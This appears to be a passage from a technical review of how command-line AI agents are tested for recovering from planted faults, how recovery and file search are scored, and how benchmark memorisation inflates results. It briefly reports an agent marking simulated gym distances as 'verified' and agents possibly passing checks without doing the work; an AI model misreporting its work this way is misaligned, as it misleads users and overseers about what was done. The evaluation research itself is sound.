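Repeating runs isn't always worthwhile. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that reruns at unchanged settings added little precision on a fixed subset of the same leaderboard Kraishan used. Kraishan's setting allowed the models considerable randomness, and his tasks had several stages at which two runs could diverge. Command-line runs are usually long too, so I expect them to vary.

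 A second clean run on a handful of tasks is a cheap way to check.

### Visible and silent faults

In Kraishan's runs, agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time after a visible fault, which produces an error message, and 58.8% of the time after a silent fault, which produces a normal-looking result with wrong content. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the clean runs, where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. Models with extended reasoning noticed faults less often than related models without it, by 9.3 percentage points, and changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. There was no measurable difference in recovery.

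Zhu and colleagues found a larger gap. Their silent faults included a negative stock count and weather data for the wrong city, which common sense should catch. When a fault occurred only once, agents took a valid recovery step in 81% of runs if it was visible and in about 28% if it was silent. When the fault was permanent, the rates were 38% and about 18%. These rates cover every run that met the fault, including runs on tasks that the model could not complete even without a fault, so they are not paired rates either.

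All four figures come from runs with a prompt that warned of failing tools, told the agent to look for missing fields and implausible values, and allowed it to stop if no approach worked. With the standard prompt, a single visible, temporary error cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 77% to 49%, but with the warning the model scored 75.5%. Kraishan tried a much vaguer instruction, to check briefly after each call whether the result was as expected, and it had almost no effect on the two Claude models he tested. Tests that warn agents about faults therefore measure something different from tests that don't.

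An evaluator has to look at the runs to find out whether a fault is silent, because it may not behave as its designer intended. *SPRING-5* (2026), which tests how agents deal with faulty tool documentation, has 20 families of faults. Six of the families meant to be silent produced rejections or refusals, and four built around other defects were silent in practice. At a command line, a corrupted data file meant to be a silent fault would not be silent if the program that reads it checked the format and printed an error.

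### Temporary faults, permanent faults and other routes

A temporary fault disappears if the agent tries again, while a permanent one requires another route or, if there is none, an honest report of the failure. In ToolMaze, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success depended heavily on the available routes. The table shows its success rates with visible faults and the standard prompt, on 100 tasks per row.

| Other routes | Clean | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
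|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 74% | 5% |
| A simple substitute | 74% | 72% | 68% |
| A different chain of tools | 74% | 78% | 38% |

Temporary faults had little effect on the agent's success rate, and neither did permanent ones when a simple substitute existed. When the agent had to assemble a different chain of tools, a permanent fault roughly halved its success rate. When there was no workaround, the agent could succeed only by stopping and reporting the problem, which it rarely did. But the standard prompt told it to complete every part of the task, so it may have been following that instruction. With a prompt that allowed stopping, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate on the same kind of task rose from 1% to 27%.

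In Hell or High Water, every fault is visible and permanent, and there is always another way to complete the task. With these faults, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% and GPT-4o's from 60.5% to 38.4%. The relative drop in accuracy ranged from 37% to 45% across the five models, all of which now have successors. Wang, Hager and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to form and carry out backup plans.

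Their own analysis suggests a narrower problem with finding the right function. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the agent's searches never returned the right function among the 4,450. The functions had meaningless names, such as `function_987`, so the agent couldn't guess what they did. When Qwen 2.5 was given only the three relevant functions, the fault reduced its performance only slightly, so it could evidently switch to another solution when it didn't have to search for one.

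### One fault or several

When a test has a single fault, the evaluator knows what the agent had to overcome. Tests with several faults may be more realistic, but their results are harder to interpret. If an agent has a 50% chance of repairing each error independently, it will repair all the errors in a README with three of them only one time in eight.

The READMEs in EnConda-Bench contain 2.25 errors on average, and an agent has to deal with everything that blocks the installation. The best result came from Claude 4 Sonnet in Repo2Run, a scaffold built for setting up environments. It proposed an acceptable fix for 47.3% of the errors but produced a working environment in only 22.9% of cases. In OpenHands, the same model's rates were 36.1% and 10.6%. Kuang and colleagues attribute the low pass rates partly to READMEs having multiple errors. They also saw agents propose the right fix and then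 leave it out of the final script, or introduce new errors while editing.

Without pass rates for the original READMEs, there is no way to tell how many of the failures the planted errors caused. Annotators had installed the original projects by hand, so a solution existed, but these agents might not have found it even without the planted errors. *EvoConfig* (2026) later evaluated agents on all 4,201 READMEs with the same measures, so its results have the same problem.

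### From simulated tools to a shell

The finding most likely to carry over to a shell is that agents miss silent faults. In both a simulated test and a shell, the model has only the text that comes back, and it has to compare that text with what the task implies. GPT-5 made this mistake in a real shell when it took an empty output for success and built a website in the wrong directory. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because results don't transfer reliably even between two simulated tests. Woo and colleagues changed how error messages reach the model, which raised success on visible errors in ToolMaze by 10.5 to 14.2 points but had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet.

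A shell offers far more alternatives than ToolMaze, which could list every valid route through a task. An agent that can't count a PDF's pages with `pdfinfo` can use another program, write its own, or search the raw file for page markers. It also knows many of these options from training, unlike the nameless functions in Hell or High Water, so that test may understate how well agents find substitutes for common programs. An evaluator can easily show that one route remains after a fault, but with so many alternatives it is very hard to show that none does, so a task meant to be impossible may have a solution that its author overlooked.

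Deleting a program can cause a temporary or a permanent fault. If an evaluator deletes `pdfinfo`, the fault is permanent only if the agent cannot reinstall it, which depends on its permissions and network access. The same deletion is therefore a different test in a container with internet access than in one without.

Simulated faults are also tidier than most real ones. Kraishan designed his so that none left an environment half-changed, and his wrong values altered only what the agent read. That is partly why a silent fault seldom affected the final state, even when the agent passed the wrong value on to the user. In a shell, an interrupted installation can leave a lock file or a half-configured package that blocks the next attempt. A repair can also do damage, for example by upgrading a library when another program needs the old version. Reliably retrying after a simulated timeout doesn't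 show that an agent would first check for anything left behind by the failed attempt.

Finally, the simulated messages are often clearer than real ones. ToolMaze's permanent faults include the message "Tool Permanently Removed", and Hell or High Water tells the agent to try a different function. A shell's `No such file or directory` doesn't identify the cause. The one test here with a real shell suggests that this matters, because Kuang and colleagues found that models were better at identifying errors in command syntax than errors in file paths, which often take knowledge of the whole repository to identify.

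That comparison covers how well models classify errors, not how well they recover from them. None of the four tests reports both clean and faulty runs of the same tasks in a real shell, so none gives a paired recovery rate for command-line work.

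## How agents recover from an error, and how recovery is measured

A paired recovery rate shows how often an agent gets past a fault, but not what went wrong when it didn't. To find that out, evaluators read trajectories, mostly from ordinary runs with no planted errors.

### Four steps

To recover from an error, an agent has to notice it, diagnose the cause, change its action and check the result. For example, an agent that sees `pdfinfo: command not found` works out that the program isn't installed, installs `poppler-utils`, and runs `pdfinfo` again to check that it works. Each step can leave evidence in the trajectory, though none of it is conclusive.

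| Step | Evidence in the trajectory | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The next message mentions the error, or the next command addresses it | The agent may notice without writing anything down |
| Diagnose | The agent names a cause, or runs a command that can tell two causes apart | The stated cause may be wrong |
| Change | The next command differs from the one that failed | A different command can rest on the same mistake |
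| Check | A later command would give different output if the repair had failed | The agent may check something the task doesn't require |

It is often hard to tell whether an agent noticed an error, because the record doesn't always include the model's reasoning. In *LiveClawBench*, Long, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models as personal assistants and found that some model families exposed more of their reasoning than others, so they avoided comparing families on it.

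Even a full record of a run may not show when the agent recognised its error. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, separately labelled the start, recognition and repair of 1,403 errors in runs where agents operated websites and desktop programs. The agents repaired 725 of these errors, but in 172 of those cases the annotators could not identify when the agent had recognised the problem. For instance, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages and then choose the right product.

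Agents also fail to act on evidence that contradicts their beliefs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude label 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on question-answering tasks. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted an agent's mistaken belief before the run failed. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 runs, acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19, and acted on it in 7. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The researchers checked only a few of Claude's labels by hand.

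### When and why runs go wrong

The most detailed evidence from the command line is in *Failure as a Process*, which Zhao and colleagues published in July 2026. They tested seven models with three scaffolds and kept the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks that all 21 combinations had attempted. Excluding incomplete runs left 1,794 runs, with more than 63,000 steps in total. About 71% of the runs came from an earlier public collection, and the researchers produced the rest under the same protocol.

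Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two people then read each failed run in full and settled every label, discussing any they disagreed on. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.83 for the causes and at least 0.94 for the timing. Both apparently started from the model's draft, which may account for some of their agreement.

The annotators marked three points in each failed run, and Zhao and colleagues used these points to calculate two intervals. The last column gives the values from their illustration.

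| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `t_err` | Step of the decisive error | 4 |
| `t_lock` | Lock-in, the step after which no successful correction was observed | 7 |
| `t_obs` | Step at which the first visible sign of the error appears | 14 |
| Fix window | `t_lock` minus `t_err` | 3 |
| Observability lag | `t_obs` minus `t_lock` | 7 |

The lag is negative if a sign appears before lock-in, when the agent can still use it.

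The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in around step 12 and the median first sign around step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Zhao and colleagues put the delay between error and first sign at about ten steps, but this is the gap between two medians, which can differ a lot from the typical delay within a run. For example, the medians for error and lock-in are five steps apart, but the median fix window, measured from error to lock-in within each run, is one step. There was no window in 39.1% of runs, and it lasted more than ten steps in 239 runs.

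Zhao and colleagues stress that lock-in means only that they saw no successful correction afterwards, so a short window doesn't mean the damage was hard to undo. If an agent never questions its mistake, lock-in will come early, even if one command at the end of the run could have repaired everything.

More than half of the decisive errors came from misuse of available information. The most common single cause, at 30.7% of decisive errors, was a false premise, meaning an unverified assumption about the task or the machine. Gaps in knowledge caused 24.0%, and neglect of a stated requirement caused 14.9%. Only 4.4% began with a misread output, and 4.1% with contrary evidence that the agent ignored.

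These last two figures are low, but they may undercount the runs that fail because the agent mishandles an error message, since the types overlap. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples of a false premise, the missing `sudo`, began with a misread message.

### A missing program read as a refusal

In that run, the agent had to create `/srv/shared` and set rules for who could use it. It noticed the error `sudo: not found` at once but misdiagnosed it as a lack of permission, although its second command had almost certainly created the directory.

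The agent then tried to create the directory in `/tmp`, again with a `sudo` command attached, and got the same message. It wrote that it was blocked in both places and would continue without `sudo`. The next command, as Zhao and colleagues print it, still contains `sudo`.

The agent then created the directory under its home folder and set the access rules there. It ran `getfacl`, which prints such rules, and saw the ones it wanted. The output also listed the directory's location as `root/srv/shared` and its owner as `root`. On Linux, `/root` is normally the administrator's home folder, so the agent had almost certainly been the administrator all along and had never needed `sudo`.

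Of the four steps, only the diagnosis failed at first, but that failure affected every later step. The agent kept changing its commands based on the same mistaken belief, and it checked its work in the wrong directory. Running `whoami`, which prints the current user's name, would have exposed the mistake after the first error. The agent could still have fixed the problem easily at any later point by setting the same rules on `/srv/shared`.

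Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their 95 failed runs. In 34 of them, the agent responded to a problem, typically with a new plan that changed its next action but kept the belief behind the error. None of these responses fully removed the error. That result is almost inevitable, because the researchers chose only failed runs and recorded the fault that led to each failure, which excludes any fault the agent had fully repaired.

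### Scoring recovery by program

People can't read every run of a large benchmark, so some evaluators have a program score recovery from the sequence of commands. In LiveClawBench, agents carry out 134 assistant tasks using simulated services, a file system and a shell. Long and colleagues search each result for words that usually indicate an error, then classify the agent's next call as an exact retry, a changed retry, a switch to another tool or giving up. From these counts they calculate recovery quality:

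```
recovery quality = (changed retries + tool switches) / errors
```

Suppose an agent meets ten errors and responds with four changed retries, two switches to another tool, three exact repeats and one stop. Its recovery quality is (4 + 2) / 10, or 0.6.

The formula gives credit for any change, useful or not. In the `sudo` case, Zhao and colleagues show four commands that failed with the same message. The agent changed its next command after three of them, so it would score 0.75 on those errors despite never questioning its diagnosis. An agent that tried forty different useless commands and then gave up would score 39 out of 40, almost as high as the 1 out of 1 for an agent that fixed the problem with its first changed command.

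Repeating a command after a transient error or stopping at an unrecoverable one counts against an agent under the formula, even though Woo and colleagues treat both as correct responses.

The classes are also much less informative at a command line. If every command goes through a single shell tool, any command other than an exact repeat counts as a changed retry, so an agent that ignores an error and moves on to an unrelated part of the task would get full credit. The keyword search misses errors of meaning, which is why Long and colleagues call its count a lower bound, but it can also count too many, for instance when an agent prints an old log file that contains the word "error". DeployBench's keyword rules for failed commands have similar weaknesses.

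Long and colleagues report a correlation of 0.36 between recovery quality and benchmark score across 17 models. A correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in six, so it is weak evidence that the measure of recovery quality is valid. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, looked at what 12 models did immediately after their first failed call to a simulated tool. Depending on the model, they retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases, and this share had little to do with accuracy. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks and GPT-4o solved 35.9%, yet both retried often. Tian and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether the action suits the error.

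Finer labels would help. *Agent-Diff* (2026) prompts a language model to look for a dozen kinds of response, such as searching for the correct value, going back for missing information, checking prerequisites before a retry, or skipping the blocked item. These labels distinguish an agent that investigates from one that merely tries something else, but they don't show whether the response worked.

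Duan and colleagues come closer to measuring that. For each error, they specify what an observer would have to see to conclude that the obstacle was gone, and they count a recovery from the first step at which that state appears. For the `sudo` case, the criterion might be that `/srv/shared` exists with the right group and access rules. Changing commands would not count as recovery unless it produced that state. The method is labour-intensive, since two models drafted the annotations and three researchers checked every one.

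The agent's own checks are easier to count. Long and colleagues measure how often an agent reads or tests something within about three steps of writing to a file or service. But such a rule would count the final `getfacl` in the `sudo` case as a check, even though the agent ran it on the wrong directory.

### Whether a monitor can see failure coming

A monitor that recognised a failing run early could stop it or prompt the agent to reconsider. To test whether a model could recognise such runs, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs, half of which had passed and half failed. They cut the runs off at various points, making 2,659 fragments, and asked the model whether each run had already locked in, without revealing how it ended.

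When the monitor flagged a run as locked in, it was right 82% of the time, but it found 18.2% of locked-in runs when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. It flagged 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero.

The early-warning figures are less damning than they look, because the monitor was asked whether a run had already locked in. Before lock-in the correct answer is no, so a perfect monitor would have given no early warning. The low detection rate is harder to excuse. Even when given the requirements, the monitor missed about seven in ten runs that, at least in hindsight, could no longer be saved.

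Some causes were much easier to spot than others. The monitor caught 38% of environment failures from the agent's behaviour alone, and giving it the task's requirements raised this only to 42%. For neglected requirements, the rate rose from 3% to 22%, and for false premises from 15% to 32%. Repeated failed installations suggest a problem in any task, but a misplaced directory can't be recognised as an error without knowing where the directory belongs.

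*Strained Coherence* (2026) tested another detector on 44 runs by coding agents. Of the 16 runs the detector flagged, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the other 28. But in the 15 flagged runs that failed, the median first flag came 84% of the way through the run.

Other monitors have scored much better, but this may be because their tasks differed in difficulty. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Chance is 0.5. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, cite published values between 0.85 and 0.94 and show that differences in task difficulty alone can produce such a value. In their example, an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor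 that gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the second 0.9 reaches an AUROC of 0.90, even though it uses no information from the runs and can't predict which attempts at either task will fail.

When only runs of the same task by the same model were compared, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in the run, and their predictions improved later. In simulations, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93.

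### Does better recovery cause success?

Most of the passed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined contained an error that the agent repaired, so making errors does not distinguish passed runs from failed ones. Visible error signals were about equally common in the two groups, at 74% and 72%. But agents acted on at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of passed runs, compared with only 37% of failed ones. Successful recovery attempts lasted a median of five steps, and unsuccessful ones lasted 12. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on whether the agent acts on an error than on whether the error is visible.

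That may well be true, but part of the contrast comes from how responses were counted. In a failed run, a response counts only if it comes before lock-in, while a passed run has no lock-in, so a response can come at any time before the run ends. In failed runs, the median first sign came around step 16 and the median lock-in around step 12, so in many of them the first sign probably appeared after lock-in. Unless the count excludes those runs, an agent that reacted promptly to the sign would still be counted as not responding.

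Recovery times are similarly hard to interpret, because a successful attempt ends when the error is fixed, while a failed one can continue until the agent gives up or reaches a limit. Failed attempts would therefore tend to last longer even if the agent worked equally well in both. Zhao and colleagues suggest capping recovery at the typical successful length, but with a median of five steps, that cap could cut off up to half of the recoveries that eventually worked. Duan and colleagues found a median of two steps for desktop tasks, but their longest successful recovery took 78.

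Hindsight also affects which error is chosen as decisive. An annotator who knows that a run failed looks for the step that caused the failure, but the same step in a passed run would be a mistake that the agent later repaired. The choice also depends on how a decisive error is defined. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure and compared it with the step that people had labelled as decisive in the same runs. The two were the same step in 40 of 88 runs, while the earliest fault came before the decisive step in 37 and after it in 11.

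Task difficulty can distort a comparison of passed and failed runs, just as it can make a monitor look better than it is. Easy tasks presumably contribute more of the passes, and they may also produce errors that are easier to repair. An agent that encounters a missing package on an easy task and an obscure kernel fault on a hard one will seem to recover better in the runs it passes, even if it handles both errors equally sensibly.

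Comparing runs of the same task can reverse a finding. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe an analysis by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 runs by coding agents. A single agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but the relationship often reversed when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task. Zhao and colleagues have up to 21 runs of each task, so they could compare passed and failed runs within each task, which would remove differences in task difficulty but not differences between models and scaffolds. They acknowledge that their comparisons between systems are observational.

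In the results from Duan and colleagues, agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they repaired every labelled error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. A single unrepaired error may be enough to make a run fail, in which case an agent can repair more errors without completing more tasks. But hard tasks could also cause both the unrepaired errors and the failures.

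Duan and colleagues also found that after repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that the agents benefit from experience. Another explanation is that the agents could already handle the types of error they repaired first.

An experiment can separate these explanations by changing one step of recovery while keeping the task the same. Tian and colleagues did this using 200 tasks with faults planted in simulated tools. After an agent failed, they gave it either ten more rounds or a brief description of what was wrong with the tools. Across five models, the extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, and the description raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 52.0% with more rounds and 84.0% with the description.

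This is much better evidence that diagnosis matters than any comparison of passed and failed runs. It doesn't isolate diagnosis entirely, because the explanation also alerts the agent to faults it may not have noticed. It also doesn't show how often agents at a command line would benefit, because the tools were simulated.

An evaluator could run a similar experiment in a real shell. In the `sudo` case, they could restore the container to its state after the first error, tell the agent that it is already the administrator, and let it continue. They would do this ten times, then ten more times without telling the agent, as a baseline. If the agent passed far more often with the correct diagnosis, the misreading of `sudo: not found` would have been a cause of the failure, and not just the first mistake an annotator could find.

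## How agents find the files they need

In the `sudo` case, the agent ended up with the right access rules on the wrong directory. Mistakes about location are easy to miss because reading or writing the wrong file usually succeeds without an error, and the agent carries on. To find out where such a run went wrong, an evaluator has to follow the agent's search.

### From the working directory to the right file

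A good search can be short. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The report was about Django, a framework for building websites, which generates methods with names of the form `get_FOO_display`. Django was overwriting users' own methods that had the same names.

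The agent listed the repository, then searched the folder `django/db/models` for the pattern `get_.*_display`, which led it to two files, `fields/__init__.py` and `base.py`. In the first, it found that Django installed its own method without checking whether one already existed. It then looked briefly at the method's code in `base.py` and identified what to change.

The table lists the steps of a fuller search. The commands are examples, and an agent may skip or repeat steps.

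| Step | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the working directory | `pwd` | Assuming the wrong directory |
| List folders | `ls -a` | Missing entries that a shortened listing leaves out |
| Search by name | `find . -name "*.yml"` | Inventing a path, or starting the search too far down |
| Search by content | `grep -rn "timeout" .` | A pattern that matches nothing useful, or thousands of lines |
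| Open candidates | `sed -n '1,200p' pool.py` | Taking part of a file for the whole |
| Follow references | `grep -rn "get_timeout" .` | Stopping where the code calls a function, not where it defines it |
| Confirm the choice | `python -c "import app; print(app.__file__)"` | Editing an outdated copy |

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, found that losing track of the working directory in an emulated Linux file system caused 23% of agents' failures with GPT-4.1, 29% with GPT-4.1 mini and 10% with o3. They changed the `cd` command so that its output named the new directory and listed its contents. With GPT-4.1, failures of this kind fell from three to one in 30 tasks. These numbers are too small to prove much, especially as they had designed the change after studying the same 30 tasks.

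The evidence on truncated output is better, although it comes from a medical database and not a shell. A tool returned only part of a patient's records by default, and agents often did not realise that there were more. With each of the three models, at least 90% of failed runs failed because the agent did not reach the data it needed. When the tool's reply also gave the total number of records and the number retrieved so far, these failures fell from ten to none with GPT-4.1. Four runs then ran out of budget and failed, partly because the agents were now reading more.

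An agent often truncates its own output, for instance by adding `head -20` to a search that might return hundreds of lines. If it gets exactly 20 lines back, it should assume there are more. Counting the matches first with `wc -l` shows whether any will be cut off.

An outdated copy is harder to notice because it looks right. A Python project may exist twice, once as the source folder and once as an installed package. If the agent edits the source folder but Python loads the installed package, the edit has no effect, and the agent may conclude that its fix was wrong. The last command in the table prints where Python loads the code from.

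### The silent `cd`

The run in which GPT-5 built a website in the wrong directory went wrong at the second step, while the agent was still looking for the repository. Zhao and colleagues print the command:

```
$ REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"
(no output)
```

Git keeps a repository's history in a hidden folder called `.git`. The `find` command looks for that folder in the current directory (`/app`) and everything below it. `head -1` keeps the first match, `dirname` removes `.git` from the end of the path to leave the repository's folder, and `cd` moves there.

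The search was probably too narrow, since the repository could have been anywhere outside `/app`. When `find` has no match, `dirname` prints `.`, the current directory, so `cd` returns exit code 0 and hides the empty result.

Checking the exit code would therefore not have helped. Nor would `pwd`, which would have printed `/app`. If `/app` had been the repository, the same command would also have left the agent in `/app`. The agent needed to ask Git:

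```
$ git rev-parse --show-toplevel
```

Inside a repository, this command prints the path of the top folder. Anywhere else, it reports that the directory is not in a Git repository. If the agent had run it at step 3, it would have seen that message three steps before lock-in and could then have searched the whole machine with `find / -name .git`.

Instead, at step 6, it ran Git commands to show the current branch and create a new one called `main`. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at this step because the agent never reconsidered its location afterwards. It wrote the site's pages without seeing an error until step 23, when `git add -A` reported that there was no repository. That error came 17 steps after lock-in and 21 steps after the mistake.

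Zhao and colleagues show no output for the two Git commands at step 6, which is odd because outside a repository both normally print the same error that `git add` printed later. The agent may have redirected the errors, or the scaffold may have read the screen too early. Either way, another advantage of using `git rev-parse --show-toplevel` as a check is that it prints a path when it succeeds, so an agent that sees no output has a reason to look again. It would have no such reason after a command like `cd`, which prints nothing when it succeeds.

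### Measuring a search

To score a search, an evaluator first needs a reference set, meaning a list of the files that the agent should find. Two standard measures compare this list with the files the agent opened:

```
recall    = reference files opened / all reference files
precision = reference files opened / all files opened
```

Suppose a service times out too quickly when it calls its database. The reference set has three files: `settings.yml`, which contains the time limit, and `pool.py` and `breaker.py`, which use it. The agent opens eight files, including `settings.yml` and `pool.py` but not `breaker.py`. Its recall is 2/3, or 67%, and its precision is 2/8, or 25%.

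The missing third file is usually the more serious problem, because the agent is unlikely to make a correct change to code it hasn't seen. Opening the six extra files used some time and tokens, but the agent may have had good reason to do so, such as ruling out another cause. However, recall alone is easy to inflate. An agent that printed all 60 files in the project would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%.

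A third measure is the number of steps the agent takes to open its first reference file. If that file is `settings.yml` and the agent opens it with its fourth command, the value is 4. A low value can reflect a good search, a bug report that names the file, or a lucky guess.

At a command line, the evaluator also has to decide what counts as opening a file. `cat pool.py` clearly counts, but `grep` can print the one line the agent needs from `breaker.py` without opening the file in the usual sense, and a Python script can read a hundred files without printing any of them. A sensible rule is to count a file if some of its contents appear in the output, and to record separately whether the agent saw all of it or only a few lines.

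The blind-edit rate measures whether an agent looks before it writes. Long and colleagues define it for LiveClawBench as follows:

```
blind-edit rate = writes to paths not read before / all writes
```

As written, the formula also counts writes that create new files, which the agent could not have read. Suppose an agent makes five writes: two to files it has read, one to an existing settings file it has not read, and two that create new files. Its blind-edit rate is 3/5, or 60%, but only the write to the settings file was careless. Among writes to existing files, the rate is 1/3, or 33%. In the silent `cd` case, the agent was creating a new website, so its blind-edit rate would have been high even in the right directory.

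Across 17 models, Long and colleagues found that those with higher blind-edit rates tended to score lower on the benchmark (correlation −0.37). This correlation is about as weak as their evidence for recovery quality, so the blind-edit rate is more useful for choosing individual runs to read than for ranking models.

### Text search, indexes and code graphs

Early coding agents often had special commands for finding files. SWE-agent, which appeared in 2024, explores code with separate actions for searching and for opening files, as *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) illustrates. Many current agents rely on ordinary text search with `grep` or the faster `rg`. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, name Claude Code and Gemini Code Assist among them. Text search needs no preparation, works in any programming language and still works when the code is broken.

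A text search finds only the words the agent thinks to search for. A user may report that "pages load twice" when the relevant function is called `fetch_retry`. An embedding index is meant to let the agent search by meaning instead. As *RepoNav* (2026) describes it, software splits the code into functions, and a model turns each function into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The agent then describes what it wants in plain language and receives the functions whose numbers are closest to those for its description.

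A code graph instead records relationships such as function calls and class inheritance. This helps with a problem like the database time limit, where the setting, the code that reads it and the code it affects may have no words in common.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of 13 coding agents and found seven kinds of search, but only one agent let the model query an embedding index. Aider ranks files with PageRank, the algorithm Google devised to rank web pages, and gives extra weight to names that come up in the conversation. Prometheus stores the code in a graph database and gives the model ten tools for exploring it.

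Lin and colleagues compared text search with a code graph on 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. They ran Codex, which searches with `grep`, and LocAgent, which explores a graph, with the same model and limits. Each agent returned a ranked list of places to change in the code, and the researchers compared this list with the patch that the project's maintainers had accepted.

| Measure | Codex (text search) | LocAgent (code graph) |
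|---|---|---|
| File@1: correct with one file | 91.2% | 72.6% |
| File@5: correct within five files | 96.7% | 86.1% |
| Func@5: all changed functions within five | 83.2% | 59.5% |
| Func@10: all changed functions within ten | 83.6% | 66.4% |

The gap is large, but the two agents also differ in their instructions and ways of working, so the search method may explain only part of it. The scores also don't describe the search itself, since an agent could open fifty files and still put the right one at the top of its list.

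Lin and colleagues' main experiment isolates the effect of structure better, because they kept Codex and its text search and changed only the code it searched. They inserted comments above functions and classes to list, for example, what calls them. Func@5 rose by 2.2 percentage points, and the agent needed 1.6 fewer rounds but used about 10% more input tokens. Results varied about half as much from run to run. Codex was already good at finding the right file. It more often failed inside the file, by stopping at a call to a function and never reaching the function itself, and a list of callers helps with that.

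How the agent receives such information matters too. In a small trial on 20 tasks, Lin and colleagues offered the agent a call graph as an optional tool, and it mostly kept using `grep`. *LARGER* (2026) also delivers graph information through text search, on the grounds that separate graph tools fragment the agent's work. But in large projects where many functions call the same few, the names of those few appear in comments everywhere and crowd out other search matches. For such projects, Lin and colleagues recommend that comments list only a function's callers, not the functions it calls.

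Other comparisons are less informative. *Better Call Grep* (2026) describes a model completing code that used a class called `Deck`. A text search for that word found the definition, while the graph-based tool GraphCoder ranked unrelated logging code first. This is a single case, and an easy one for text search because the code to be completed already contained the exact name. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) cites an experiment by Sen and colleagues in which text search matched or beat an embedding index, but the agents were searching records of conversations. People in conversation rarely use fixed names for ideas the way programmers do in code, so the result may not apply to code search.

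### When the reference set has only one solution

The accepted patch is a convenient reference set because it already exists for every task, but it records only one of possibly several ways to fix a problem. In the time-limit example, the maintainers might have raised the limit in `settings.yml`, while an agent changes the default in `pool.py`. If the agent's change passes the tests, it has solved the task, but it gets no credit for choosing `pool.py` if the reference set contains only `settings.yml`.

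The patch also lists only files that someone changed. To make a safe change, an agent may need to read the tests, the documentation and every place that uses the function. Reading files outside the patch lowers its precision, while an agent that opens only the right file and edits it without checking what depends on it gets a perfect score.

Scoring rules also differ for patches that change several files. Lin and colleagues' Func@5 requires the agent to name every changed function, whereas other researchers accept any one file from the patch, so results under the two rules are not comparable.

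An evaluator can use successful runs to see how much a reference set leaves out. If an agent passes the verifier without opening any of the reference files, someone should read that run. Either the agent found another valid solution, which the reference set should include, or it passed without doing the work. It also helps to keep one list of files that a solution must change and another of files that are reasonable to read, and to calculate precision against both lists together.

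### Paths that a model remembers

Searching may not fully explain Codex's 91.2% score on SWE-bench Lite. SWE-bench's repositories are public and popular, so a model has probably seen their files in training, and perhaps the bug reports and patches as well.

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested for this by removing the search. They gave ten models the name of a repository and the text of a report, but no access to the code, and asked which file needed changing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched any file in the accepted patch. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, OpenAI's o3 did best with 76%. On 245 tasks from seven popular repositories outside SWE-bench, such as NumPy and pandas, the best result was 53% in the paper's text and 56% in its chart.

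Some reports mention the file's path, which makes the answer easy. On reports with no path or import statement, o3 still scored 70% for Verified, compared with 47% for the outside repositories.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model remembers the task. Anyone who knows the machine-learning library scikit-learn could guess that a fault in `RidgeClassifierCV` is in the folder for linear models. Memory better explains the difference between the two sets, although the people who checked the Verified tasks may also have favoured reports that make the location easier to guess.

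Liang and colleagues distinguish between remembering particular tasks and knowing particular repositories well, but their results don't settle how much each contributes. They also tested 217 mostly newer reports from the SWE-bench repositories. The best accuracy on these reports is 59% in their chart, close to that for outside repositories, which points to memory of the tasks. But the figure in their text is 68%, which would leave a larger role for knowing the repositories.

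This experiment shows that models can often find files without searching, but not how much this ability affects their scores when they can search. Chen and colleagues published a test of this in September 2026. They disguised the repositories by renaming files, folders, classes and functions, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the reports, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. The agent saw the new names everywhere, including in the report, so searching for a name from the report still worked.

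All four models ran in mini-SWE-agent on Verified tasks. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation.

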